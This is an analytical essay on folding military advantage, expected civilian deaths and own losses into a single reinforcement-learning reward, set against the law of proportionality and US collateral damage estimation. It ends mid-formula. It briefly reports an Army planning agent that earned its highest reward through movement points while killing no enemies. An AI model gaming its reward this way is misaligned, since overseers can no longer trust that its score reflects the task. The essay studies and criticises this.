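# Combining Military Advantage, Civilian Harm and Own Losses in One Reward

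## What does it mean to combine military gain, civilian harm and own losses in one reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulation, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to make the total reward as large as possible. Some researchers now apply this method to military planning, where the outcomes that matter include military gain, harm to civilians and losses among the force's own soldiers. The people who build the agent have to combine these outcomes into one reward, which means deciding how much of one makes up for how much of another.

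The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Designers usually make later rewards count for less, by means of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common value, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of one that arrives at once. In a military simulation, a death late in the run therefore counts for less than an early one, though the designer may not have intended this.

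The standard training algorithm needs a single number to determine which of two policies is better. As *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains, if the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, one policy may do better on the first objective and worse on the second, and the lists alone don't rank them. Turning each list into one number, a step known as scalarization, restores the ranking. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the much stronger claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of one such signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it. The algorithm's need for one number therefore doesn't show that every military aim can be expressed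 as one.

### The weighted sum

The simplest scalarization multiplies each quantity by a factor and adds up the results:

R = wM·M − wC·C − wL·L

M is the military advantage, the concrete and direct gain that the planner anticipates from the attack. C is the civilian harm, measured below as the expected number of civilian deaths, so a one-in-ten chance of 120 deaths counts as 12. L is the force's own losses, meaning deaths and injuries among its soldiers. Each w is a weight. Civilian harm also includes injuries and damage to homes and hospitals. Including these in C requires further weights inside it, and counting only deaths amounts to setting those weights to zero.

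Only the ratios of the weights affect how plans are ranked, because doubling all three weights doubles every plan's score and leaves the order unchanged. (Some training algorithms add a fixed bonus for varied behaviour, and then the overall size of the weights can matter too.) So the designer can set wM = 1. Then wC is the number of points of advantage that make up for one expected civilian death, and wL is the number that make up for one own loss. The ratio of two weights sets how much of one quantity the agent will trade for another. With wL = 2 and wC = 0.5, the agent accepts up to four expected civilian deaths to spare one of its own soldiers.

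Suppose a staff has two plans with equal own losses, so those losses cancel out. Plan A has an advantage of 10 and 12 expected civilian deaths. Plan Z has an advantage of 2 and no civilian deaths. With wM = 1, plan A scores 10 − 12·wC and plan Z scores 2. The scores are equal when wC = 8/12, or about 0.67.

| wC | Score of plan A | Score of plan Z | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | A |
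| 0.67 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | Z |
| 1.00 | −2 | 2 | Z |

If plan Z lost one more soldier than plan A, the preference would change at (8 + wL)/12 instead, or about 0.83 for wL = 2. The weight on soldiers therefore affects how many civilian deaths the agent will accept.

Published rewards for planning agents have this form, but with some terms missing. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype meant to generate courses of action for small-unit leaders. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers attacks an enemy squad in a digital copy of a mock village at an Army training centre in California. The agent earns 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and loses 5 if its own squad dies. It also earns 0.45 for each enemy killed and loses 0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed, an exchange rate of about 1.1 enemy soldiers for one friendly soldier. The reward has no term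 for civilians, which amounts to wC = 0. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks et al., 2021) describes an earlier agent, trained in the strategy game StarCraft II, that earned 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and lost 10 for each of its own. Its reward also had no term for civilians.

Corbett's results also show that a high reward doesn't always mean success in the mission. In four of the five training variants the agent killed no enemy soldiers, yet one of those four had the highest average reward, 8.66. The only variant in which it killed any averaged 2.04. Corbett attributes the failure to early convergence on a locally good path. The reward table suggests that the points may have come from movement. The agent earns 0.002 for every decision that brings it closer to the enemy, and an episode can last 5,000 steps, so it can earn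 up to 10 points from movement alone. Destroying the whole enemy squad, soldier by soldier, earns about 9.5.

The penalty for losing can also distort behaviour. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for training teams of agents, a team receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the penalty often led agents to avoid combat altogether. *TABX* therefore counts a tie on health when time runs out as a defeat for the agents' side.

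### The missing unit of military advantage

Analysts can count deaths, so twelve expected deaths means the same thing in any plan or city, even when the forecast is uncertain. Military advantage has no such unit, and the 10 and the 2 in the example are scores that somebody assigned.

Suppose the staff grades advantage from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. Plan A now has 100 and plan Z has 20, and the preferred plan changes at wC = 80/12, or about 6.67. A staff that keeps its old weight of 1 switches from plan Z to plan A, by 88 points to 20, although neither plan has changed. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) warns more generally that if the weights stay constant, the ranking of options depends on the scoring scales.

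To address this part of the problem, decision analysts can ask how much it is worth to move from the worst to the best level on each scale. Parnell and Trainor (2009), who taught at the US Military Academy, recommend this in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* instead of asking how important one objective is compared with another, a question they call inadequately defined. The weight then changes with the scale, so a wC of 1 on the old scale becomes 10 on the new one.

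Swing weights do not settle whether plan A deserves its 10. If a second analyst gives it 7 and leaves plan Z at 2, the preference changes at wC = 5/12, or about 0.42, so a staff with wC = 0.5 switches from A to Z. Counting cannot show which analyst is right. Hayes and colleagues point out that prices can serve as the weights for goods that people buy and sell. An air-defence site has no market price in lives. Likewise, a question in *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how language models handle military law and doctrine, gives the harm as 15 civilian casualties but the advantage only as "significant". Its model answer restates the legal rule without deciding the case.

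One way around the difficulty is to divide each quantity by its largest possible value, so that they all run from 0 to 1. *Brittle by Design* (2026) does this for an agent that coordinates wildfire response. Its reward gives a weight of one quarter each to burnt area, the cost of that area, emissions and casualties, and it divides casualties by the region's population. One death therefore lowers the reward by 0.25 divided by the population, so a death counts for less where more people live, even though the four weights are equal. The reduction is 0.00025 in a region of 1,000 people and a hundredth of that in a region of 100,000.

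Another way around the problem is to count enemy dead or destroyed units, as the two Army rewards do. This gives M a unit of measurement but can change the agent's goal. A chess program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, an agent rewarded for kills may pursue them and fail in its mission to hold a bridge.

### Training an agent, ranking plans, judging an attack

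A single reward used to train an agent in simulation shapes a very large number of decisions that no person reviews individually. The designer sees the resulting behaviour and adjusts the weights if it looks wrong. Hayes and colleagues call this a semi-blind process, because the designer tries only some of the possible reward functions and may settle for acceptable behaviour that is far from the best available. They also warn that doubling a weight need not double the corresponding outcome. If the designer's superiors later change how they weigh gain, harm and losses against each other, an agent trained on a single reward generally needs retraining.

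When a staff uses the combined number to rank finished plans, officers can also see the separate figures for M, C and L. They can vary wC to see where the order changes, and they can overrule the result. The ranking still depends on the weights. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) combines several criteria into one payoff to choose a strategy for one side, and acknowledges that the final criterion relies strongly on parameters the analyst sets beforehand.

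Judging one attack on its own, rather than comparing plans, requires a fixed line between acceptable and unacceptable, most simply R = 0. If we leave own losses aside and set wC = 0.75, plan A scores 1 and passes, even though plan Z scores 2 and would rank higher. Plan A fails only when wC exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. If the staff added 5 points to every advantage score, the ranking would stay the same, but plan A would pass at any weight up to 1.25. A verdict on one attack therefore needs advantage scores with a meaningful zero, which a ranking does not need because it uses only the differences between scores.

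Armed forces already assess individual attacks under a legal rule and a set procedure. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (quoted in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025). Whether the rule allows weights fixed in advance is a separate legal question. Military analysts use a set procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict the civilian harm from a planned strike. It can supply a figure for C, but it does not measure M, so it cannot show that the harm is excessive.

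Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, tried to compute the proportionality judgement itself. They simulated an hour in which an operator and an AI system assess a planned cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences, where the attack could also cut hospital data links. Their "proportionality score" was positive for only 44% of the hour, which they treat as a reason to delay, abandon or replan the attack. Part of that result arises because the model's military advantage depends partly on how much authority the operator has delegated to the AI system, so the advantage falls when the operator takes authority back. It is hard to see why disabling an air-defence network should be worth less for that reason.

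*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis, 2026) presents two reinforcement-learning models that classify outcomes as proportional or disproportional based on injuries, fatalities, damage to objects and military advantage. The second model also considers psychological harm. Both use rules the designer encoded, so a correct classification shows that a model has learned those rules, but not whether the rules match the law.

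### Why anyone wants the single number, and why others object

The first attraction of a single reward is consistency. Parnell and Trainor describe how the US Army ranked about 100 of its installations for the 2005 round of base closures. The law required one model for all of them, and the Army used a weighted sum. A weighted sum that included casualties would likewise trade them against military gain at the same rate in every strike, whoever was on duty.

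Speed is a second reason. Corbett assumes that a squad or platoon leader has about six hours to plan, and the training runs took 2.6 to 3.8 hours on one desktop computer. The runs did not produce a usable plan, however, and Corbett now proposes to start the training from the leader's own plan.

The argument from openness seems the strongest of the three. A lawyer or a minister can dispute a weight that is written down, and Parnell and Trainor designed their method partly to record the reasons for each weight.

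Hayes and colleagues object that a single reward gives the decision to the wrong people. The engineer who sets the weights has to guess the preferences of those who ought to decide, such as a government, and how the agent will respond. Hayes and colleagues add that a single score explains little. In their example, a household robot breaks a vase and can report only that the alternative had a value 3.451 lower, when its owner would want to know that swerving risked hitting the dog. An officer who asks why the agent preferred plan A needs the expected deaths and losses of each plan, which one total does not contain.

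Other objections concern who makes the judgement. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) holds that people must consider an AI system's results in the current situation, usually with some form of human control. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* adds that the legal duties in targeting bind only human decision-makers. A commander who follows the score is therefore still responsible for the attack.

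Defenders of the single number can point out that every decision implies an exchange rate, but the rates implied by different decisions may not fit a single weight. A commander who picks plan A, and accepts the scores of 10 and 2, has acted as if one civilian death weighed less than 0.67 points of advantage. Suppose the same commander, a week later, turns down a strike worth 4 points more than the alternative because it would probably kill one civilian. That choice puts the weight above 4, so no single wC fits both. The commander may have been inconsistent, or the two cases may have differed in something that M, C and L leave out. Only someone who looks at both cases can tell which, and fixing the weight beforehand means treating the difference as a mistake without that check.

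## Does the law of proportionality allow the weights to be fixed in advance?

The commander picked plan A and a week later refused a strike that would probably kill one civilian. He or she may have applied the law correctly both times, unless the proportionality rule contains an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm that somebody could write down before the attack.

The proportionality rule is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight. States first put it into a treaty in Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, if the harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. The article lists such an attack as an example of an indiscriminate attack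 (Crimes of War, *Art 51*). The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, assumes that the same wording also states customary law, which binds states that never joined.

Article 57 adds duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must refrain from any attack that would break the proportionality rule, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would do so. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one they can attack with the least danger to civilians.

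The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the "overall" advantage. An attack can therefore be unlawful without being a crime, and a weighted sum would need two weights to show the difference. Suppose the lawful limit lay at wC = 0.75 and the criminal one at 0.4. An attack with an advantage of 6 and 12 expected deaths would score −3 at the first weight and 1.2 at the second, so it would be unlawful but not clearly excessive. Gillard warns against reading the criminal limits into the proportionality rule. A designer who set wC from criminal judgments would make that mistake, and the agent would accept too much harm.

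### What counts as civilian harm

Gillard's two main tests for including harm in C are that it would not occur without the attack and that a reasonable person planning the attack should have foreseen it. The number of steps between the attack and the harm does not matter. If damage to a power station stops water purification plants and people die of disease as a result, those deaths count as long as each step was foreseeable. Executions that the enemy carries out in revenge do not count, because they do not come from the physical effects of the attack. A simulation that ends when the shooting stops leaves out the disease deaths. Raising wC would not correct this, because the omitted harm is large for a strike on a power station and zero for a strike on a trench.

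A plain count of deaths fits the law fairly well. In June 2016 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Université Laval brought about 20 military, academic and government experts to Quebec to discuss the rule. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, by Gisel, reports the experts' views, which are not ICRC positions. Several held that in every conflict "a life is a life", whatever the civilian's age or side. One suggested that medical staff might weigh more because they save other civilians, but others were sceptical.

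Fixed weights suit damage to buildings less well. Gillard would give more weight to a damaged water plant if earlier attacks had already hit others, whereas a linear term gives the first plant and the last the same weight. The Quebec experts agreed that life ranks above property, but disagreed over whether damage could ever be serious enough to outweigh a single life. The designer of a weighted sum has to decide that question. If one shop weighs a hundredth of a life, 101 shops outweigh a life. The only way to prevent this inside the sum is to give shops a weight of zero, and then the agent can destroy them without penalty.

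### Which gains count, and over how many strikes

The advantage must be military. Gillard excludes political and economic gains, any weakening of civilian morale, and speculative gains. She asks that the advantage be "identifiable and quantifiable", although she also says that neither side of the comparison can be measured with mathematical precision.

Reinforcement learning can easily count gains that the law excludes. If the designer rewards the agent only when the whole campaign succeeds, training credits every earlier action that made success more likely, however long the causal chain. A strike can then score well for reasons that no planner could state, although planners are legally expected to state the advantage clearly. Gillard also points out that the advantage has to be direct but the harm does not. The agent's discount factor ignores this difference and reduces late gains and late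 deaths at the same rate.

Uncertainty about whether a strike will succeed is a further problem for the weighted sum. Suppose killing an enemy commander is worth 40 points and the strike has a one-in-four chance of success. Its expected advantage is 10, so the weighted sum treats it the same as a strike certain to gain 10 points, if the expected deaths are equal. Van den Boogaard distinguishes them in his doctoral thesis, *Proportionality in international humanitarian law* (2019), by making the probability of success a third factor beside advantage and harm. He argues that planners should be "pretty sure" of the effects, and that if they aren't, the harm they accept must be far lower than in a reliable operation. His example is the American attempt to kill Saddam Hussein and other leaders from the air in 2003. According to Marc Garlasco, a former chief of high-value targeting, 50 strikes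 killed a couple of hundred civilians and hit none of their intended targets. Gillard instead adjusts the weight of each effect by its likelihood, which is close to taking an expected value.

M also depends on where the attack begins and ends. When they ratified the protocol, ten states, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, declared that the advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. Suppose two air-defence sites cover the same approach. Destroying one leaves the approach closed and is worth 2 points, while destroying both opens it and is worth 10. Each strike carries 4 expected civilian deaths. With wC = 0.75, the first strike alone scores 2 − 3 = −1, but the pair scores 10 − 6 = 4. Gillard accepts this kind of grouping when the targets depend on one another, provided that the planner counts harm over the same group of strikes. She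 warns against mixing the two, which here would mean counting the pair's 10 points but only one strike's 4 deaths, for a score of 7.

Lawyers disagree about how much of a military operation may be considered when judging the advantage of a single attack. The usual example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944, which drew German attention away from Normandy and had little value except as part of the landings. Some writers would count the whole campaign, while others insist on a finite operation with defined limits. The designer of a training run has to make this choice when setting the start and end of each episode, before any real attack exists.

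Grouping attacks can also work against the attacker. In the *Kupreškić* case, judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that many attacks of doubtful legality might add up to an unlawful pattern. Gillard finds little support for this and considers the result counter-intuitive. A weighted sum with fixed weights and independent attacks always matches her view, because attacks with positive scores cannot have a negative total.

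### "Excessive" and "greater than"

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war whom van den Boogaard quotes, thinks the rule bans only attacks in which there is no proportionality at all between the aim and the harm, so a slight excess of harm would not make an attack unlawful. Van den Boogaard would weigh harm against advantage and, if they balance, have the commander postpone or cancel the attack, because the rule exists to protect civilians and only the advantage has to be "concrete and direct". He adds that civilians already bear the risk of honest mistakes, faulty intelligence and weapons that malfunction. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol likewise gives priority to the civilian population where there is reason to hesitate.

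A weighted sum can accommodate much of this dispute. If harm becomes excessive only when it is twice as heavy as the advantage, the designer can set wC to 0.5 instead of 1. The distinction between "excessive" and "greater than" therefore affects the size of the weight but does not rule out using one.

The shape of the boundary between lawful and unlawful attacks is harder to fit into a weighted sum. Van den Boogaard grades both advantage and harm as marginal, minor, medium, major or massive, and argues that the boundary on the resulting grid isn't straight. At the low end, a marginal advantage cannot justify even marginal civilian harm, because it is unlikely to be concrete and direct. A sum with wC = 0.5 would still allow an attack worth 1 point with one expected civilian death. At the high end, the protocol bans some attacks outright, such as a bombardment that treats separate targets in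 a city as one. Near the middle, van den Boogaard expects a zone in which reasonable commanders may reach different answers without breaking the law. To reproduce this, the designer would have to add a minimum for M, a prohibition that no score can override, and a way to mark cases where the law allows either answer.

Grades have weaknesses too. Van den Boogaard cites a suggestion by Wright, another legal writer, that a force might call two to four civilian casualties moderate and five or more substantial. Five deaths and fifty would then get the same grade, though a simple count would distinguish them.

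### Precautions come before the balance

A favourable balance does not excuse harm that the attacker could have avoided. Suppose plan A, which has an advantage of 10 and 12 expected civilian deaths, could go ahead at night with the same advantage and only 3 expected deaths. At wC = 0.5, the daytime version scores 4 and the night version 8.5. An agent that compares the two would pick the night version at any positive weight. But a test that approves every attack with a positive score would also approve the daytime version, which would breach Article 57.

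The comparison helps only if the night attack is among the options. Article 57 requires planners to look for less harmful ways of attacking, whereas a weighted sum only scores the options it is given. A trained agent does search, but only among the actions in its simulator. If the designer left out smaller bombs, warnings to residents or waiting for better information, the agent cannot choose them, however heavily the reward weights civilian deaths.

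Precautions can also reduce military advantage. The Quebec experts noted that a night attack may find fewer enemy fighters in the building. If the night attack is worth only 7 points, it still scores higher than the daytime attack at wC = 0.5 (5.5 to 4), but lower at wC = 0.25 (6.25 to 7). Several states read "feasible" as practically possible in light of both humanitarian and military considerations, so the law allows some trade-off here too. But the law treats whether the night attack is feasible and whether the remaining deaths are excessive as separate questions, while the weighted sum uses wC to decide both.

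According to Gisel, US targeting staffs assess proportionality at the end, after taking all feasible precautions, while some European forces assess it early and then repeatedly. Some experts feared that the US sequence could lead officers to call an attack proportionate merely because they had taken every precaution. With a positive score, a staff may make the opposite mistake and stop looking for precautions.

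A weighted sum fits the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets better than it fits proportionality. When the targets offer equal military advantage, any positive wC favours the one with the lower expected civilian harm. But a term for own losses could reverse that order, and lawyers disagree about whether soldiers' safety may count as military advantage.

### The reasonable commander

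The law judges an attack by the information that the commander had, or could reasonably have had, beforehand. Expected values suit this requirement because they also describe what the planner could foresee. One Quebec expert added that commanders should revise their expectations when earlier strikes turn out differently from the forecast. Such a revision changes C and M but need not change the weight.

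In the *Galić* case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances could have expected excessive casualties. Lawyers usually call this person the reasonable military commander. Henderson and Reece, who traced the history of the standard, describe it as objective but qualified. The commander's training, experience and information matter, but the decision must still agree with what a hypothetical reasonable commander would have concluded. In Quebec, one expert thought the standard inherently subjective, and another replied that the law cannot simply instruct an officer to decide subjectively.

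The legal sources lean heavily towards case-by-case judgment. The ICRC's commentary leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment and relies on their common sense and good faith. An Israeli military manual of 2006 states that there is "no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit. Cohen and Zlotogorski, who have studied how the rule works in practice, conclude that it depends too much on context for any uniform standard. Gillard goes less far, calling "excessive" a wide but not indeterminate standard and noting that commanders make the comparison constantly.

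Published cases show how much room the law leaves for different weights. Canadian military guidance accepts an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing beside it, and rejects the destruction of a whole town to remove a small pocket of enemy troops. Almost any plausible weight would give those answers. In 2010 the German federal prosecutor decided that an attack on fuel tankers would not have been disproportionate even if the attackers had anticipated dozens of civilian casualties, citing the destruction of the tankers and the deaths of senior Taliban. One Quebec expert raised the case of a strike expected to kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and about 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school, and found no clear answer. Most of the group thought that the law could work with that kind of margin.

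### The case against numbers

Some legal scholars object to the arithmetic itself. Gunneflo and Noll describe a cost-benefit way of thinking that turns targeting into an optimisation problem of minimising civilian harm and maximising military advantage. The weighted sum is that problem written as a formula. Critics call this outlook "quantification logics" and trace it back to the Vietnam War, when the US military measured its control of the countryside by scoring hamlets. The scores rested on subjective entries, and officials manipulated the data. The critics call the underlying error of treating whatever cannot be measured as irrelevant the McNamara fallacy, after the defence secretary of the time.

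The critics argue on legal grounds that deciding what is "excessive" takes a person who reasons in good faith about the circumstances, drawing on law, ethics and experience. That reasoning should include mental harm, displacement and lost livelihoods, which are hard to convert into data. The critics would train commanders by analogy, using past cases in which students compare the harm that planners expected with the harm that followed. They accept calculation as an aid to judgment but reject a fixed threshold.

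Critics also predict that once an officer sees a figure, it will anchor the decision. Woodcock uses the term "choice architectures" for the ways a system steers people by how it presents options, and warns that such systems reduce the friction in human judgment. Officers under time pressure may then defer to the output, lose the skill to question it and approve whatever appears on the screen. Critics see the same danger in cut-off values, even though these were meant to settle only who must approve a strike. They also fear that proportionality, which they regard as a final safeguard, will become the main question and push precautions aside. If the harm accepted in one round of strikes shapes the estimates for the next, the accepted level may drift upwards.

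The prediction about officers needs evidence, and it could be wrong for a force with good training or a well-designed display. The legal argument does not depend on such evidence, and it applies more strongly to an agent that trains on a fixed reward, because no officer weighs the individual attack during training. The designer makes one judgment, when choosing the weights, before the circumstances of any attack exist.

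### Rates implied by decisions

Defenders of weights reply that every decision implies an exchange rate, and for a single attack that rate takes the form of a bound. Leaving own losses aside, a commander who approves an attack acts as if wC were no higher than M/C, its advantage divided by its expected civilian deaths. A commander who refuses one because of the harm acts as if wC were at least M/C. Holding off is a decision too, so it also implies a bound. Three decisions by the same officer might look like this:

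| Decision | M | C | M/C | Implied bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | wC at most 0.83 |
| Refuses | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | wC at least 0.60 |
| Refuses | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | wC at least 1.00 |

The first two decisions imply a weight between 0.60 and 0.83. The third is inconsistent with the first, and a defender of weights would want the officer to explain the inconsistency.

The officer may have refused the third attack because a less harmful method was available, because the intelligence was poor, or because a policy stricter than the law applied. In Libya in 2011, for example, NATO set an expectation of zero civilian deaths or injuries. In any of these cases, the refusal is not evidence of the rate at which the officer weighs lives against advantage.

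Court rulings present the same difficulty. Israel's High Court held that shooting at a sniper firing from his porch would be proportionate even if it incidentally harmed a civilian, but that bombing the building and harming scores of residents and passers-by would not be. The court referred to people harmed, not killed, so its ruling sets no bound in deaths. Even a designer who counted every person harmed as one unit of C would get a range from one to scores, which is too wide to guide an agent. The upper bound is also doubtful, because the duty of precaution would forbid the bombing whatever the weight if soldiers could shoot the sniper instead.

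An implied rate is therefore weak evidence that the commander used one. An officer may refuse any attack on a building with children inside, reason from a remembered case, or follow a lawyer's advice, and still make choices that fit some value of wC. Two officers who agree on every past case can disagree on the next because one was weighing and the other was following a rule. The bounds also depend on scores for M that somebody has to assign after the event. The reply does at least show that refusing to use numbers does not avoid the trade-off, and that contradictory decisions need reasons.

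The argument from inspection is stronger. Article 36 of the protocol (ICRC edition) requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. It is debatable whether this covers planning software. If it does, a reviewer who reads the reward of Corbett's squad-planning agent can see at once that it contains no term for civilians, but cannot inspect a commander's unstated rate in the same way.

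Opening the weights to inspection could also help an enemy. The Quebec experts disagreed about publishing old targeting records, partly because a future enemy might exploit them. An enemy who knew wC could calculate how many civilians to keep near a rocket launcher so that every strike on it would score below zero. States could show the weights to their own lawyers and keep them from the public, but then outsiders could not dispute them.

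Some experts in Quebec confirmed that armed forces have for many years used grids that rate advantage and harm, sometimes with figures instead of words. Van den Boogaard reports a proposal by Guisández Gómez to award points for a target's importance to each side and adjust them for factors such as distance. Many of the experts valued such tools as support for a commander's decision, but not as a replacement for it.

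### Weights that vary with circumstances

Defenders can also give up the constant weight. The designer could raise wC when earlier attacks have already damaged the water supply, or lower the value of M when the intelligence is poor. If the designer writes these adjustments down beforehand, the reward is still fixed in advance, but as a formula that gives a number for each listed circumstance. Several Quebec experts opposed writing checklists into the law because no list can anticipate every situation, and the same objection applies to the formula.

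At the other extreme, a person sets the weight after studying the attack, and can then reproduce any verdict. For any attack with some military advantage M and some expected deaths C, a weight of half M/C approves it and a weight of twice M/C rejects it. So the claim that the law "can be written as a weighted sum" is trivially true if the weights may take any value in any case. It becomes informative only when the designer limits how the weights may vary, and advocates of case-by-case judgment reject that limit.

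The Quebec experts generally gave a civilian life the same value in every conflict, and thought that context mostly changes the military advantage. Destroying the same tank may justify more civilian deaths in a war where the tank matters more. On this view, a constant wC is compatible with the law as long as a commander scores M afresh for each attack. Most of the judgment would then lie in deciding whether the tank is worth 3 points or 10. A staff that ranks finished plans can work this way. But an agent in training needs a score for M after every simulated attack, so a formula has to supply it, and that formula fixes the part of the judgment that the experts wanted to leave open.

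### Can unlike values be compared at all?

Every rate, written or implied, assumes that military advantage and civilian deaths can be compared. Gillard calls them incommensurable, and they do lack a common unit, but that alone does not make comparison impossible. Few people would hesitate to say that destroying a town to clear out a handful of enemy soldiers is excessive. Gillard adds that human rights law also involves weighing unlike things against each other, such as restrictions on rights and national security.

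Measuring both sides in the same unit would not settle how to weigh them either. One Quebec expert described an attack meant to stop an unlawful enemy attack on civilians, so both sides of the comparison are civilian lives. If the strike would kill 8 civilians and save 10, we would still have to decide how to balance the 8 deaths against the 10 lives saved.

Philosophers disagree about the hard cases between the extremes. Joseph Raz argued that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a commander thinks carefully about plan A and plan Z and finds neither better. If the plans were equal, reducing plan A's expected deaths from 12 to 11 would make it the better plan. Many people would still hesitate, which suggests that the plans were never equal. A weighted sum cannot reproduce that hesitation, because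 at wC = 8/12 both plans score 2, and one fewer death raises plan A's score to about 2.67.

Ruth Chang explains the hesitation by proposing a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Options on a par are comparable, but numbers on a single scale cannot represent how they compare. John Broome suggests that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is, so borderline cases have no definite answer. Another possible view is that an exact answer exists but people do not know it.

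If the exact answer exists, one set of weights is correct and the designer's task is to find it. If the comparison is vague, a range of weights represents it better than a single one. Plan A would then count as better than plan Z only if it scored higher at every weight in the range. With a range from 0.5 to 1, plan A scores 4 to plan Z's 2 at the lower end and −2 to 2 at the upper end, so neither plan counts as better. This resembles van den Boogaard's zone of reasonable disagreement. Some of the grids that Gisel describes treat certain results similarly, by sending the decision to a higher commander. If Raz or Chang is right, a designer who picks one weight inside the range is making a choice that the values do not settle.

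Training on a single reward still requires choosing one weight from the range. The ICRC commentary's preference for civilians in cases of doubt favours the upper end, where wC = 1 and plan Z scores highest. An agent trained at that weight would reject some attacks that a reasonable commander could lawfully order. Its commanders could identify those attacks only if the designer also kept the scores calculated with the lowest weight.

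## What do collateral damage estimates measure?

The weight wC multiplies a forecast of civilian harm, so its effect depends on what the forecast counts. Armed forces already make such forecasts through collateral damage estimation. The United States has released one version of its procedure, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015, CJCSI 3160.01B), in enough detail for an outsider to follow the arithmetic. Version 01C and then 01D (May 2021) replaced it, so current details may differ. Defense Daily (2021) reported that version 01C removed cut-off values, the casualty figures above which a strike needs higher approval, from the method.

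The Joint Chiefs treat the estimate as one input to a commander's decision and accept that the objective, the law, the rules of engagement and the risk to friendly forces may outweigh it. The French forces' joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), likewise presents its method as decision support rather than a restrictive framework. In a reward, however, the estimate enters the total directly as C, and nobody reconsiders it for each simulated attack.

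### From the no-strike list to the fifth level

Collateral damage estimation starts before anyone proposes an attack, with the no-strike list that each US regional command keeps. The list covers places, organisations and other entities that serve civilian purposes and that the command's forces may not attack. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Joint Staff briefing on an earlier version of the method, divides the list into two categories. The more sensitive one includes hospitals, schools, religious sites, refugee camps and dams. The other includes homes, hotels, markets, public utilities and any facility with an unknown function. A school can lose its protection if the enemy stores weapons in it. Analysts must also consider buildings near the target that are not on the list, unless the buildings are clearly uninhabitable.

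For a particular target, the staff then has to answer five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or environmental hazards within the weapon's range of effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause?
5. Is the harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

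Analysts work through the second, third and fourth questions in five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target, using a radius from a table, and look for civilian buildings or gathering places inside it. If they find none, they rate the strike "low" and stop. Otherwise they move to a more detailed level. Level 1 uses one radius that covers almost every conventional weapon in the US arsenal. Level 2 is limited to precision-guided weapons, level 3 to a particular warhead and fuse, and level 4 accounts for how well nearby buildings resist blast. Each level generally shrinks the hazard area by restricting how the force may attack, and the Joint Chiefs note that these restrictions can raise the risk to the mission and friendly forces.

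Only level 5 produces a casualty estimate. Some targets, such as a power station that serves both an army and a city, require that estimate whatever the earlier levels show. Analysts count the people inside such a facility as civilians unless they have better information.

A strike rated "low" at an earlier level can still cause harm. Outside the radii used for the first three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open has a less than 10% chance of serious injury. Suppose ten people stand just outside the hazard area and each has a 5% chance of serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.5 per strike, or 100 over 200 such strikes. A designer who enters C = 0 for every strike rated "low" would record none of them. This may be a reasonable simplification for an officer judging one strike, but an agent's reward adds up the results of many strikes.

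### The casualty calculation

At level 5, analysts calculate the casualties for each affected building or outdoor area:

casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

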